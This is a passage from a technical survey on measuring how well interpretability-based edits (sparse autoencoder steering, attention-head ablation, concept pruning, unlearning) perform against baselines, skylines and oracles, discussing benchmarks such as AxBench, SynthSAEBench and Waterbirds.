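Their main answer is that bad attributes would have produced a bad dictionary. When they instead described each prompt by its first, second and third names, which seems just as natural, the resulting features approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Features built from IO, S and Pos passed the reconstruction and control tests, and these attributes match the information that Wang and colleagues found moving between the heads. People might also want to change these attributes, so it is fair to ask whether a dictionary lets them do so.

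Different dictionaries can pass the same tests. In the invented example, adding half of the order feature to each name gives (3, 0, 0.5) for "Mary, coming first" and (0, 2, 0.5) for "John, coming second", which still add up to (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary with a feature for each name in each position, and it gave almost the same reconstructions as the original one. Good reconstruction therefore cannot show which features the model "really" uses.

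Their other answer is to let the SAE use any latents. For example, a model might represent a name as a gender plus a small correction for the particular person. Neither latent would look much like the supervised feature for Mary, but changing both could work just as well as changing that feature.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) supports testing dictionaries by edits rather than by resemblance. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model with known features and looked for latents whose direction closely matched a feature's. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 matching latents never became active when the feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE and 1 of 7 in an SAE for GPT-2 Small.

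This happens partly because the toy model stores some features in exactly opposite directions. The usual similarity measure ignores sign, so it matches both features to one latent, but the latent can be active for only one of them. Bal also found that such a latent can still steer the feature it fails to detect, so the same latent can fail a test of detection and pass a test of control.

The freedom that Makelov and colleagues give the SAE is limited. With k = 2, a dictionary that splits each name into gender and a correction cannot make the full change, which takes two removals and two additions. They report that allowing more changes helped ordinary SAEs only slightly, so this limit was probably not the main reason for the low scores. More fundamentally, the control test uses the chosen attributes to write the counterfactual prompts, and only the reconstruction test does not use them.

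Earlier circuit research also doesn't provide the answer for most tasks that matter in practice. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are templates and that finding good attributes takes work. For example, nobody has a comparable account of what leads a model to flatter a user, so a supervised dictionary for that behavior would have much weaker support.

### When the true features are known

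Artificial data avoids the objection entirely. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations by adding up known features, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to appear together, and many belong to hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The benchmark treats each SAE latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matches best, then averages the F1 scores.

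The best SAEs scored about 0.88, and probes trained with the correct labels scored 0.974. A perfect detector would score 1, so about 0.09 of the SAEs' 0.12 shortfall was avoidable with labels. This split is approximate because the probes covered the 4,096 most common features, while each SAE was scored on whichever features its latents matched.

Features in this data are linear directions by design, which is the case SAEs are meant to handle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore argue that an SAE that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real model. Such a failure also weakens the argument that SAEs do badly on language models only because those models' features aren't linear.

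Some of the SAEs' shortfall is due to their size, since they had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. An SAE that is too small reduces its reconstruction error by blending features that tend to appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the mismatch on purpose, because SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than the number of features they are supposed to find.

Knowing the true features also makes it possible to see that an SAE can reconstruct well without learning them. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction in these experiments but were among the poor ones at detecting features. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the reconstruction of these SAEs improved while their F1 fell, because they were exploiting the overlap instead of learning the features.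 On a real model, where nobody can check the features, the better reconstruction would have looked like an improvement.

A good score on artificial data doesn't guarantee a good score on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features a real model has, how strongly those features are correlated and how much they overlap. Real models may also have structure that nobody has thought to simulate. They suggest using artificial data to find out why a design fails, then testing promising designs on real models, where the reference again has to come from labels that people chose.

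## Steering generated text: tuned references and oracles that see the score

Steered text has no single correct answer to check against, so someone has to rate each response. Researchers also have to pick a latent, a layer and a strength for every edit. With noisy ratings and many settings to choose from, they can easily build a reference that no usable edit could match.

### How AxBench scores a response

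Wu and colleagues took the concepts for their steering benchmark, AxBench, from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for SAE latents. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B. Every concept is therefore the label of a latent in the SAE under test, which should help the SAE if the label is right.

The steered model answers everyday instructions that usually have nothing to do with the concept. A language model acts as judge and gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brings in the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

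score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is 0, so is the score.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same rule and give examples. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma-2-9B correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" but added a warning about drinking. The judge gave it c = 2, i = 2 and f = 1, so it scored 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got c = 2 but i = 0, so it scored 0.

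Edit strength matters a lot under this rule. In AxBench, stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction, while weak steering may leave the concept out. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one using five instructions, and scored it on five others.

### A baseline at the top

The table sorts the main methods by the information they use about the concept. Each score is the average over the two layers tested.

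| Method | Information about the concept | Role | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Its description | Baseline | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| *SAE latent* | The latent's automatic label | The edit | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent picked with labels | Labelled examples | Same-edit skyline | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | Skyline for adding any one vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
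| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | Skyline for adding any one vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| LoRA | Labelled examples | Task oracle | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| LoReFT | Labelled examples | Task oracle | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Difference in means adds a single vector to the activations, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also adds a single vector, but trains it to make the example responses more likely. LoRA adds trained weights, while LoReFT trains a somewhat richer edit to the activations.

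For prompting, another language model turns the description into an instruction that is placed before the user's request. Unlike the SAE edit, prompting has no strength setting to tune using the judge's scores, so it is clearly a baseline. On Gemma-2-9B, the best task oracle, LoReFT, scores below this baseline, with a headroom of −0.30. On the smaller model, LoReFT and prompting are level.

One reason may be that these oracles are weak. Fine-tuning used only 72 example responses per concept, and more might have helped. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting benefits from earlier training, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. That matters when testing whether SAEs find real concepts, but not to a developer who just wants the model to mention baseball.

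The share of headroom recovered depends heavily on the choice of top reference. AxBench has no score for the unedited model (B), but a response that leaves out the concept gets 0, so B should be close to 0. If B is 0, the SAE edit on Gemma-2-9B recovers about 0.28 of the headroom below LoRA and about 0.15 of that below prompting.

ReFT-r1 adds a single vector at the same layer as the SAE and scores 0.35 higher on Gemma-2-9B, so much better vectors exist. Using labels to pick the SAE latent gains nothing, which on its own would suggest that the original choice was already good. Taken together, the two results mean that the SAE does badly either because it has no latent close to the better vectors or because the labels led to the wrong choice of latent.

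Wu and colleagues used the labels to find the latent that best detects the concept. The chance that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering didn't improve. Ordinary linear probes also detect the concept well, at 0.94, but have a steering score of only 0.10. A skyline that uses labels for the wrong objective may therefore be no better than the edit it is compared with.

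### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by separating latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. One latent in Gemma is active on the word "primary". Turning it up high makes the model write "school school school", as if the last word had been "primary". Another latent makes the model write about hair, and at the right strength the sentences still make sense. Latents that do both well are rare. Those that respond to the input are common in early layers, and those that affect the output are common in late ones.

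To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours. They then give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up. If the highest-ranked of those tokens has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

The latent's output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. Computing the score takes one or two runs of the model and no labelled examples, so it can be part of the edit.

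In Arad and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the scores Wu and colleagues reported, 0.191 and 0.140. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' score was there before any filtering, so that part must come from other differences in how Arad and colleagues steered or scored.

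The filter probably also makes the test easier. Each concept in AxBench belongs to a latent, so dropping a latent seems to drop its concept, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. Arad and colleagues say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that is the ratio to LoRA, and the ratio to prompting is 51%.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports higher AxBench scores on three models after choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. The relative gain was largest on Gemma-2-2B and smallest on Gemma-2-9B. The original scores therefore understate what SAE latents can do, even when the latents are chosen without labels.

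### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply, from May 2026, is the experiment with latents matched to Stack Exchange tags. They used eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and worked in four steps:

1. For each latent and post, they computed the fraction of tokens on which the latent was active. If this was above a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag.
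2. They scored each pairing of latent and tag with a version of F1 adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable.
3. They removed tags with too few posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs.
4. They held each chosen latent at 20 different strengths and used cross-validation over 20 instructions, so they never scored a strength on the instructions used to pick it.

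They did this at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the latents scored close to LoRA's 0.6 in AxBench, while the original SAE edit scored less than 0.2.

If we treat this result as an upper bound for the same edit, it suggests that most of the gap between SAEs and LoRA came from badly chosen and badly labeled latents, and little from limits on what a single latent can do.

Some of the evidence supports this. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the new steering procedure can't explain the improvement. The gap to prompting mostly closed in the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the latent's name. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that matching latents to tags accounted for most of the improvement.

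But the tags also determined which concepts were tested, since only the 50 best matches were kept. A developer who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't swap it for one that the SAE represents well.

In AxBench, by comparison, Wu and colleagues kept the list of concepts fixed, used labels to pick the latent for each, and saw no gain. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the amount of labelled text and the use of the output score, but the freedom to choose concepts may account for a good part of the improvement. Better names can't be the whole explanation, because Jørgensen and Hansen also found that their chosen latents steered better than random ones even under the old Neuronpedia labels.

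The comparison with LoRA has a related problem, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench and nobody trained LoRA on the new concepts. It might have done better on them, as prompting did. The result is also limited to one model so far, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs.

Another difference they list looks smaller than they suggest. They say AxBench used a single strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. The actual change was to base each choice on 15 instructions instead of 5, which should make it more reliable.

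To get a cleaner upper bound, researchers could use half the posts to pick a latent for each tag on a fixed list, steer towards every tag, and run prompting and LoRA on the same list. So far, the reply shows that some SAE latents steer about as well as LoRA typically does, but not that researchers can use labels to find such a latent for most concepts.

### Choosing a setting for each example

Wu and colleagues chose one strength per concept. An edit could go further and use a different setting for every input. To see how much this might gain, researchers often run every setting on every test example and keep the best score each time. Let s(i, k) be the score of setting k on example i. Then

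best fixed setting = the largest, over k, of the average of s(i, k) over i

per-example oracle = the average, over i, of the largest s(i, k) over k

The second number can't be lower than the first, because the oracle could always use the best fixed setting throughout. This oracle sees the outcome itself, which is an extreme kind of privileged information.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, used it to choose the layer at which to add a steering vector. Their 13 datasets contain questions with two answers, one of which shows a target behaviour. They measured how steeply the model's preference for that answer rises with the strength of the vector. Compared with the best fixed layer, choosing the best layer for each question improved this slope by 55% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Gadgil and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the best layer from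 the question, and it consistently beat the fixed layer, so at least some of this improvement is achievable in practice.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the gap between an oracle and a usable selector more fully in *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference*. Their edit sets small activations in the model's feed-forward blocks to zero while the model generates text. They pick these activations by size rather than by interpreting them, but choosing among settings raises the same problem. There are 24 settings, which combine six places to edit, two thresholds and two ways of ranking. In most of the tasks, the model has to call a software tool. The scores measure how closely its text matches a reference answer, without running the tool.

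| Model and number of settings | Usable choice | Its gain | Oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 24 settings | Learned selector | +4.27 | +11.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 settings | One fixed setting | −0.11 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 settings | One fixed setting | −0.22 | +2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 other settings | One fixed setting | −0.05 | +3.59 |

The gains are in percentage points over the unedited model. The selector on Qwen3.5-9B uses features such as the output's format and the model's early confidence to predict which setting will do best, and it recovers 36% of the oracle's gain. A version that used only the settings, and no information about the example, gained 1.76 points, so a fair part of the selector's gain didn't depend on choosing a setting for each example. Some of the selector's features describe the edited outputs, so using it in practice could require running several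 edits for every input.

The other rows are harder to interpret. On Qwen3-8B, the setting that did best on training examples was slightly worse than no edit, while the oracle gained almost seven points. The right setting could vary from one example to the next, in which case a good selector would find it. The edits could also be changing answers more or less at random, with the oracle selecting the changes that happen to help.

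### How noise creates headroom

Suppose that a fraction q of the test items are unstable. On these items, every setting, and the unedited model too, is right with probability p, independently of the others. On all other items the edit makes no difference. No setting is better than any other, or better than no edit. An oracle choosing among K settings fails on an unstable item only if all K settings fail, so its expected gain is

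gain = q · [1 − (1 − p)ᴷ − p]

With q = 10%, p = 0.5 and K = 24, the chance that all 24 fail is less than one in ten million. The oracle gets practically every unstable item right, while the unedited model gets half of them:

gain = 0.10 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

No selector could recover any of these five points of headroom on new runs, however good its features were.

Real settings aren't fully independent, since they all edit the same model, but a few independent tries are enough to produce the gain. Two independent settings give 2.5 points, three give 3.8 and five give 4.7. Harder items make the problem worse. If the chance of a right answer on the unstable items is 10% instead of 50%, the oracle with 24 settings gains 8.2 points.

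Xu and colleagues ran the unedited Qwen3.5-9B twice on the same 128 examples, always taking the most likely next token, and 4 of the 128 scores still changed. If unstable items behaved like coin flips, two runs would disagree on half of them, so about 6% of items would be unstable and 24 independent reruns would raise an oracle's score by about three points. This estimate is rough because it rests on four items, and a changed score may have changed only slightly. When they switched off one of the GPU routines for computing attention, the two runs agreed completely.

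Edits can change a model's answers more than a rerun does. In an earlier experiment with one version of the edit on 1,319 school maths problems, 128 answers (9.7%) switched between right and wrong under at least one setting. Of the three settings with published counts, one raised the number of correct answers by 9, and the other two lowered it by 5 and 2. The unedited model had got 49 of those 128 problems wrong, so an oracle could gain up to 3.7 percentage points, while the best of the three settings gained 0.7.

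Some of these switches may be real effects, since one setting may reliably fix a certain problem. Researchers can check by choosing the best setting for each example on one run and scoring it on a second run with different random seeds. In the coin-flip case, the whole gain disappears on the second run. They can also compute the same oracle over 24 slightly disturbed runs of the unedited model, which shows how much an oracle gains when there is no edit to choose.

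The same caution applies to choosing sets of latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some random subsets of the top-ranked latents steer better than the highest-ranked ones, and presents this as direct evidence that better combinations exist. They may well exist, because rankings of single latents handle overlapping effects poorly. But with enough random subsets, some will beat the highest-ranked latents by chance, so the best subsets need to be retested on new prompts. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the steering strength on one set of instructions and scoring it on another.

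Gadgil and colleagues compute their slopes from the model's probabilities rather than from sampled text, so the slopes contain little of this kind of noise. Their oracle can still be impossible to match if the best layer depends on details of a question that no predictor could learn from a few hundred examples.

### An oracle with the selector's own features

A more useful reference would use only the information available to the selector. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) built one for a different problem in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*. Three people had labelled the emotion in each turn of a set of conversations, and the researchers wanted to predict the next turn's labels from some of the current turn's labels. Their policy decides which turns should get more annotators under a limited budget, based on features available before anyone annotates the turn.

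The usual oracle for such problems uses the true labels of the next turn to determine where extra annotators would have helped. Part of its advantage comes from chance outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Wen and colleagues therefore added a second reference, which uses the same features and type of regression as the policy but is fitted directly to the test data, including the outcomes.

The table shows how much each method reduced prediction error compared with giving every turn one annotator. The total budget is the same throughout, and the columns represent three collections of conversations.

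| | IEMOCAP | M3ED | EmoWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.094 | 0.119 | −0.021 |
| Reference limited to the features | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.007 |
| Oracle that sees the outcomes | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.124 |
| Policy's share of the oracle's gain | 35% | 41% | below 0 |
| Policy's share of the limited reference's gain | 83% | 93% | below 0 |

On IEMOCAP and M3ED, the policy achieves nearly all the gain that the limited reference shows is possible with its features, so fitting the same features better would add little. Compared with the oracle, the policy seems to miss more than half of the possible gain. On EmoWOZ, the oracle's gain is about 18 times that of the limited reference. The features contain almost no useful information, but someone who saw only the oracle's gain would probably keep working on the policy.

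The 83% and 93% are the best results, though. At the other four budgets Wen and colleagues tested, the policy recovered 49% to 82% of the limited reference's gain on these two collections. The limited reference isn't a strict upper bound, and at the largest budget on EmoWOZ it did very slightly worse than equal allocation.

The same method would work for choosing among edits. Suppose Xu and colleagues fitted their selector directly to the test examples, using the same features, and it gained 5 points (an invented number). The real selector's 4.27 points would then be 85% of what the features allow, and the remaining 7 points up to the oracle would be noise or would need new features. If the fitted selector gained 10 points instead, the features would look more promising and better training might be worthwhile. The fitted selector has to be as simple as the real one, because a flexible enough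 model could memorise the best setting for every test example and reproduce the oracle.

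## Image classifiers: references trained with group labels

An image classifier's answers are either right or wrong, so scoring them doesn't require a judge model. A good oracle needs group labels, though, and these are often hard to get. A group label records an image's class and whether the image contains the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a standard test, the classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background. Most of the training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well on them by using only the background, but it would then misclassify a gull in a forest.

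*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific markers in the images, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. A group label here would give both the diagnosis and the hospital.

### Two ways to train on group labels

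Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that a biased network has already learned to recognise birds but gives the background too much weight. Researchers take the same number of images from each group and retrain only the last layer on this balanced set.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes all the weights. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a network with weights θ, the aim is to find

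min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, which the large groups dominate. Group DRO instead gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant, so the amount added for a group of 8 images is seven times the amount for a group of 392. Group DRO only works with strong regularisation, because a large network can memorise a small group's images and bring their training loss to zero without learning to recognise birds.

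*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls methods that use group labels "the upper bound of debiasing methods". Published scores on large datasets partly support this. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for Group DRO. Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to images a first model got wrong and uses group labels only for tuning, gets 86.7%. But on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, all three score between 69.3% and 70.1%. More labels also don't guarantee a better oracle, since DFR scores higher than Group DRO on Waterbirds but needs group labels only for the validation images, while Group DRO needs them for every training image.

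### Pruning concepts

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) ran an early experiment with both a same-edit skyline and a task oracle. They found a direction in a network's activations for each of many concepts, such as "dog" or "stripes", and trained a linear classifier on how strongly each image showed each concept. To edit the classifier, they set a concept's weight for one class to zero.

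The tests covered ten scenarios in which a class changed between training and testing. In one, every training image of a table also contained a dog, and no test image did. The oracle was the same kind of classifier, fine-tuned on some images from the test setting and scored on others from that setting, so its privileged information was a sample of the test setting rather than group labels.

The unedited classifier's accuracy was 65.6% and the oracle's was 85.9%. Pruning the known spurious concept raised accuracy only to 68.6% (S = 0.15). When the researchers also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to restore their original total, accuracy rose to 75.0% (S = 0.46). The rescaling needed no extra information and probably corrected an imbalance between the classes that pruning had caused, similar to the misplaced cut-off that may have limited SHIFT on Gemma.

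In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to prune in nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but nobody told them which one was spurious. They removed between three and four concepts on average, in about 34 seconds. For the skyline, a program removed the same number of concepts, each time picking the one whose removal most improved accuracy in the test setting.

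| | Accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.0% | 0 |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | −0.08 |
| *Pruning by volunteers* | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| Same-edit skyline | 74.0% | 0.59 |
| Task oracle | 82.4% | 1 |

The volunteers scored 10.5 points below the oracle. Better choices from the same ten concepts would close about 2.1 points of that gap, and closing the other 8.4 would need another kind of edit. The skyline may be slightly too low, because it removes as many concepts as the volunteers did, even if removing fewer would have been better. The scores cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits harmed other classes.

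The work on SHIFT did not test whether people can notice a spurious feature that nobody has named. This experiment comes close to doing so, and all 30 volunteers improved average accuracy. But "cat" stands out in a list of ten concepts for recognising keyboards, and a subtler cue might not.

### Ablating attention heads in CLIP

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify a bird without further training by checking whether the image is closer to a phrase about waterbirds or one about landbirds. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote CLIP's image representation as a sum of contributions from its attention heads and found short texts that described each head's output. They used these texts to pick out the heads related to location, then replaced those heads' contributions with their averages.

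On ViT-L, the medium-sized of three CLIP models, the edit raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five tries. The researchers picked that try by its test score, which favored the control, but the edit still beat it by 15.2 points, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. On ViT-H, the largest model, the edit raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

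The comparison has no task oracle, so S is unknown. The 72.9% could be close to the highest score CLIP's representation allows, or well below it. Using DFR's 92.9% as the reference would not settle this, because that score comes from a different network trained on Waterbirds.

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) later provided some of the missing references. Its own edit, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), uses images of birds on mismatched backgrounds to compare the heads that matter most when CLIP is wrong with those that matter most when it is right. LTC ablates the first set and strengthens the second using a language model's descriptions of the birds. It needs group labels to find the mismatched images, but a second version uses CLIP's own predictions of the background instead.

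| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Heads chosen by reading their descriptions | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| LTC with guessed groups | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| LTC with group labels | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| JTT | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| JTT and LTC together | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

The contrastive adapter is a small trained network added to CLIP. With the adapter as the top reference on ViT-L, choosing heads by their descriptions recovers 0.44 of the headroom, and LTC with group labels recovers 0.77. These shares are probably too high, since JTT and LTC together beat the adapter on all three models. Still, the trained methods' results show that head ablation left a lot of room for improvement.

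The two LTC rows report the same edit with and without privileged information, in this case real group labels. Using these labels raised the score by 11.5 points on ViT-B and slightly lowered it on the other two models.

Even the unedited model's score is uncertain. Unedited ViT-H scored 37.2% in the 2023 experiment and 50.3% in this one, and head ablation on ViT-L fell from 72.9% to 61.8%. Differences in the phrases given to CLIP could explain some of this. Taking B from one paper and M from another could introduce an error of more than ten points, before any error from the choice of oracle.

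### SAE latents and single weights

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that suppressing SAE latents in CLIP improved performance on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. On CelebA, they suppressed latents for blond hair to improve gender classification. Published Group DRO and DFR scores on CelebA are for the opposite task, recognising blond hair when gender is the spurious feature, so they can't serve as O for this edit. To calculate S, researchers would have to train an oracle on the same CLIP model for the same task.

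In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change one weight and report results that match or beat the best existing methods without group labels. To find the weight, they treat the spurious feature as a separate class and train the last layer of a copy of the network to recognise it. This seems to require example images of the feature, which is less than a full set of group labels but more than an ordinary biased training set provides. A fair baseline should be given those images too.

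### Corrections compared on scarce data

Delzer and Bender's study, from April 2026, compares explanation-based corrections with DFR and Group DRO when images are scarce. For eight of their nine tests, they used only 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. Each minority group, meaning a combination of class and cue that contradicts the usual pattern, had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on each dataset and applied five corrections to it:

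- DFR, using 8 training images from each group.
- Group DRO, starting from the biased network instead of from scratch.
- P-ClArC, which finds the direction of the cue in the activations, removes it from every image and fine-tunes the later layers.
- RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- CFKD, which generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher says whether the true class has changed, and the images where it hasn't go into the training set with their original labels.

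The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four groups, in percent. "One" and "two" are the numbers of minority groups.

| Task and cue | Biased network | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (two) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| The same (one) | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling; watermark (two) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
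| The same (one) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair; gender (two) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| The same (one) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour tissue; hospital's colour cast (two) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| The same (one) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

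CFKD did best on six of the nine tests, but its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups. CFKD therefore used privileged information that the other methods lacked, even though it doesn't need group labels itself.

In this table, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC get the same group labels as DFR and Group DRO, so comparing these four methods tests different actions with the same information. The better ClArC method beat both label-trained references on seven tests, though by less than two points on the two blond-hair tests. The references did better on the follicles and, by 0.3 points, on one of the tumour tests. On that tumour test, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, against 65.3% for P-ClArC.

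### When the oracle has eight images

If DFR were the oracle for the first row, the headroom would be one point and P-ClArC would have S = 27.5. With Group DRO, S would be 2.7. For the smiling task with one minority group, DFR scored below the biased network, so the headroom would be negative. These numbers are almost useless for judging P-ClArC because the references are far below what is possible. The task is trivial for a network that uses the square, as CFKD's 94.5% shows.

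DFR failed because it reused images from the network's own training set, and in most of the tests the network already classified all 32 of them correctly. The loss was close to zero, so retraining hardly changed the last layer. On the follicle data, which had 93 training images in its smallest group, the network classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly beforehand. There DFR gained 10.2 points and came second to CFKD. DFR's inventors recommend using images the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably hurt DFR.

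Too few validation images cause a separate problem. With two images in a minority group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A correction that is right half the time on each of two minority groups has a 1/16 chance of getting all four of their validation images right. If researchers try 50 independent settings this bad, there is a 96% chance that at least one will get all four right.

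Something similar happened with P-ClArC on the follicles, even though that dataset is less extreme. The setting that did best in validation scored 76.6% on the test set, but would have scored 81.1% with another way of estimating the cue's direction. Searching over many settings makes the problem worse, so RR-ClArC, which has many to tune, was especially unreliable. Group DRO has few settings, and its gains were steadier.

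The study also tests what happens without true group labels. Delzer and Bender grouped images by which parts the network had relied on, using a technique called SpRAy, and took the cue labels from those groups. Comparing each ClArC method with and without the true labels gives a same-edit skyline:

| Average group accuracy (%) | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy |
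|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (two) | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Square (one) | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling (two) | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Tumour (one) | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

In three of the ten comparisons, the skyline scored lower than the edit made without true labels. In the first row, the SpRAy labels were wrong for only about 3 of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC's score changed by 7.2 points. A difference of that size between an edit and its skyline therefore doesn't show how much true labels help in this setting. SpRAy was also not fully independent of privileged information, because the researchers usually had to pick out the groups by eye, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same. On the other four tests, they could not get usable labels.

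Delzer and Bender wanted to know which correction works best for someone with very few images, such as a small hospital, so every method in their comparison should have the same data. An oracle for measuring headroom should instead get more minority images than the edit's developer has. CFKD's teacher, trained on equal groups, is closer to such an oracle, and its own accuracy would have been a better value for O than any label-trained score in the table.

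If no more minority images exist, researchers can draw several different sets of eight, train the oracle on each, and report the spread. They can also train it on two, four and eight images per group. If accuracy is still rising at eight, the oracle is too weak and inflates S.

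## Erasing concepts and knowledge: references that never had them

When researchers debias a classifier, a higher score is better, and the oracle shows how high it might go. But a company that has to delete an author's books from a language model wants the model it would have had without them. That model would still get some questions about the books right, by sensible guessing or from reviews in its training data, so an edited model that gets every such question wrong has changed too much.

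The natural task oracle is a retrained model, which has the same design and training recipe but never sees the unwanted material (the forget set). It does see everything else (the retain set). For any measure m, researchers should report two distances from it:

distance on removed material = | m(edited, forget set) − m(retrained, forget set) |

distance on everything else = | m(edited, other data) − m(retrained, other data) |

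Both should be close to zero. The share of headroom recovered, S, still makes sense on the forget set, but the target is now 1. A value of 2 means the edit overshot the target by the full headroom.

### Benchmarks that include a retrained model

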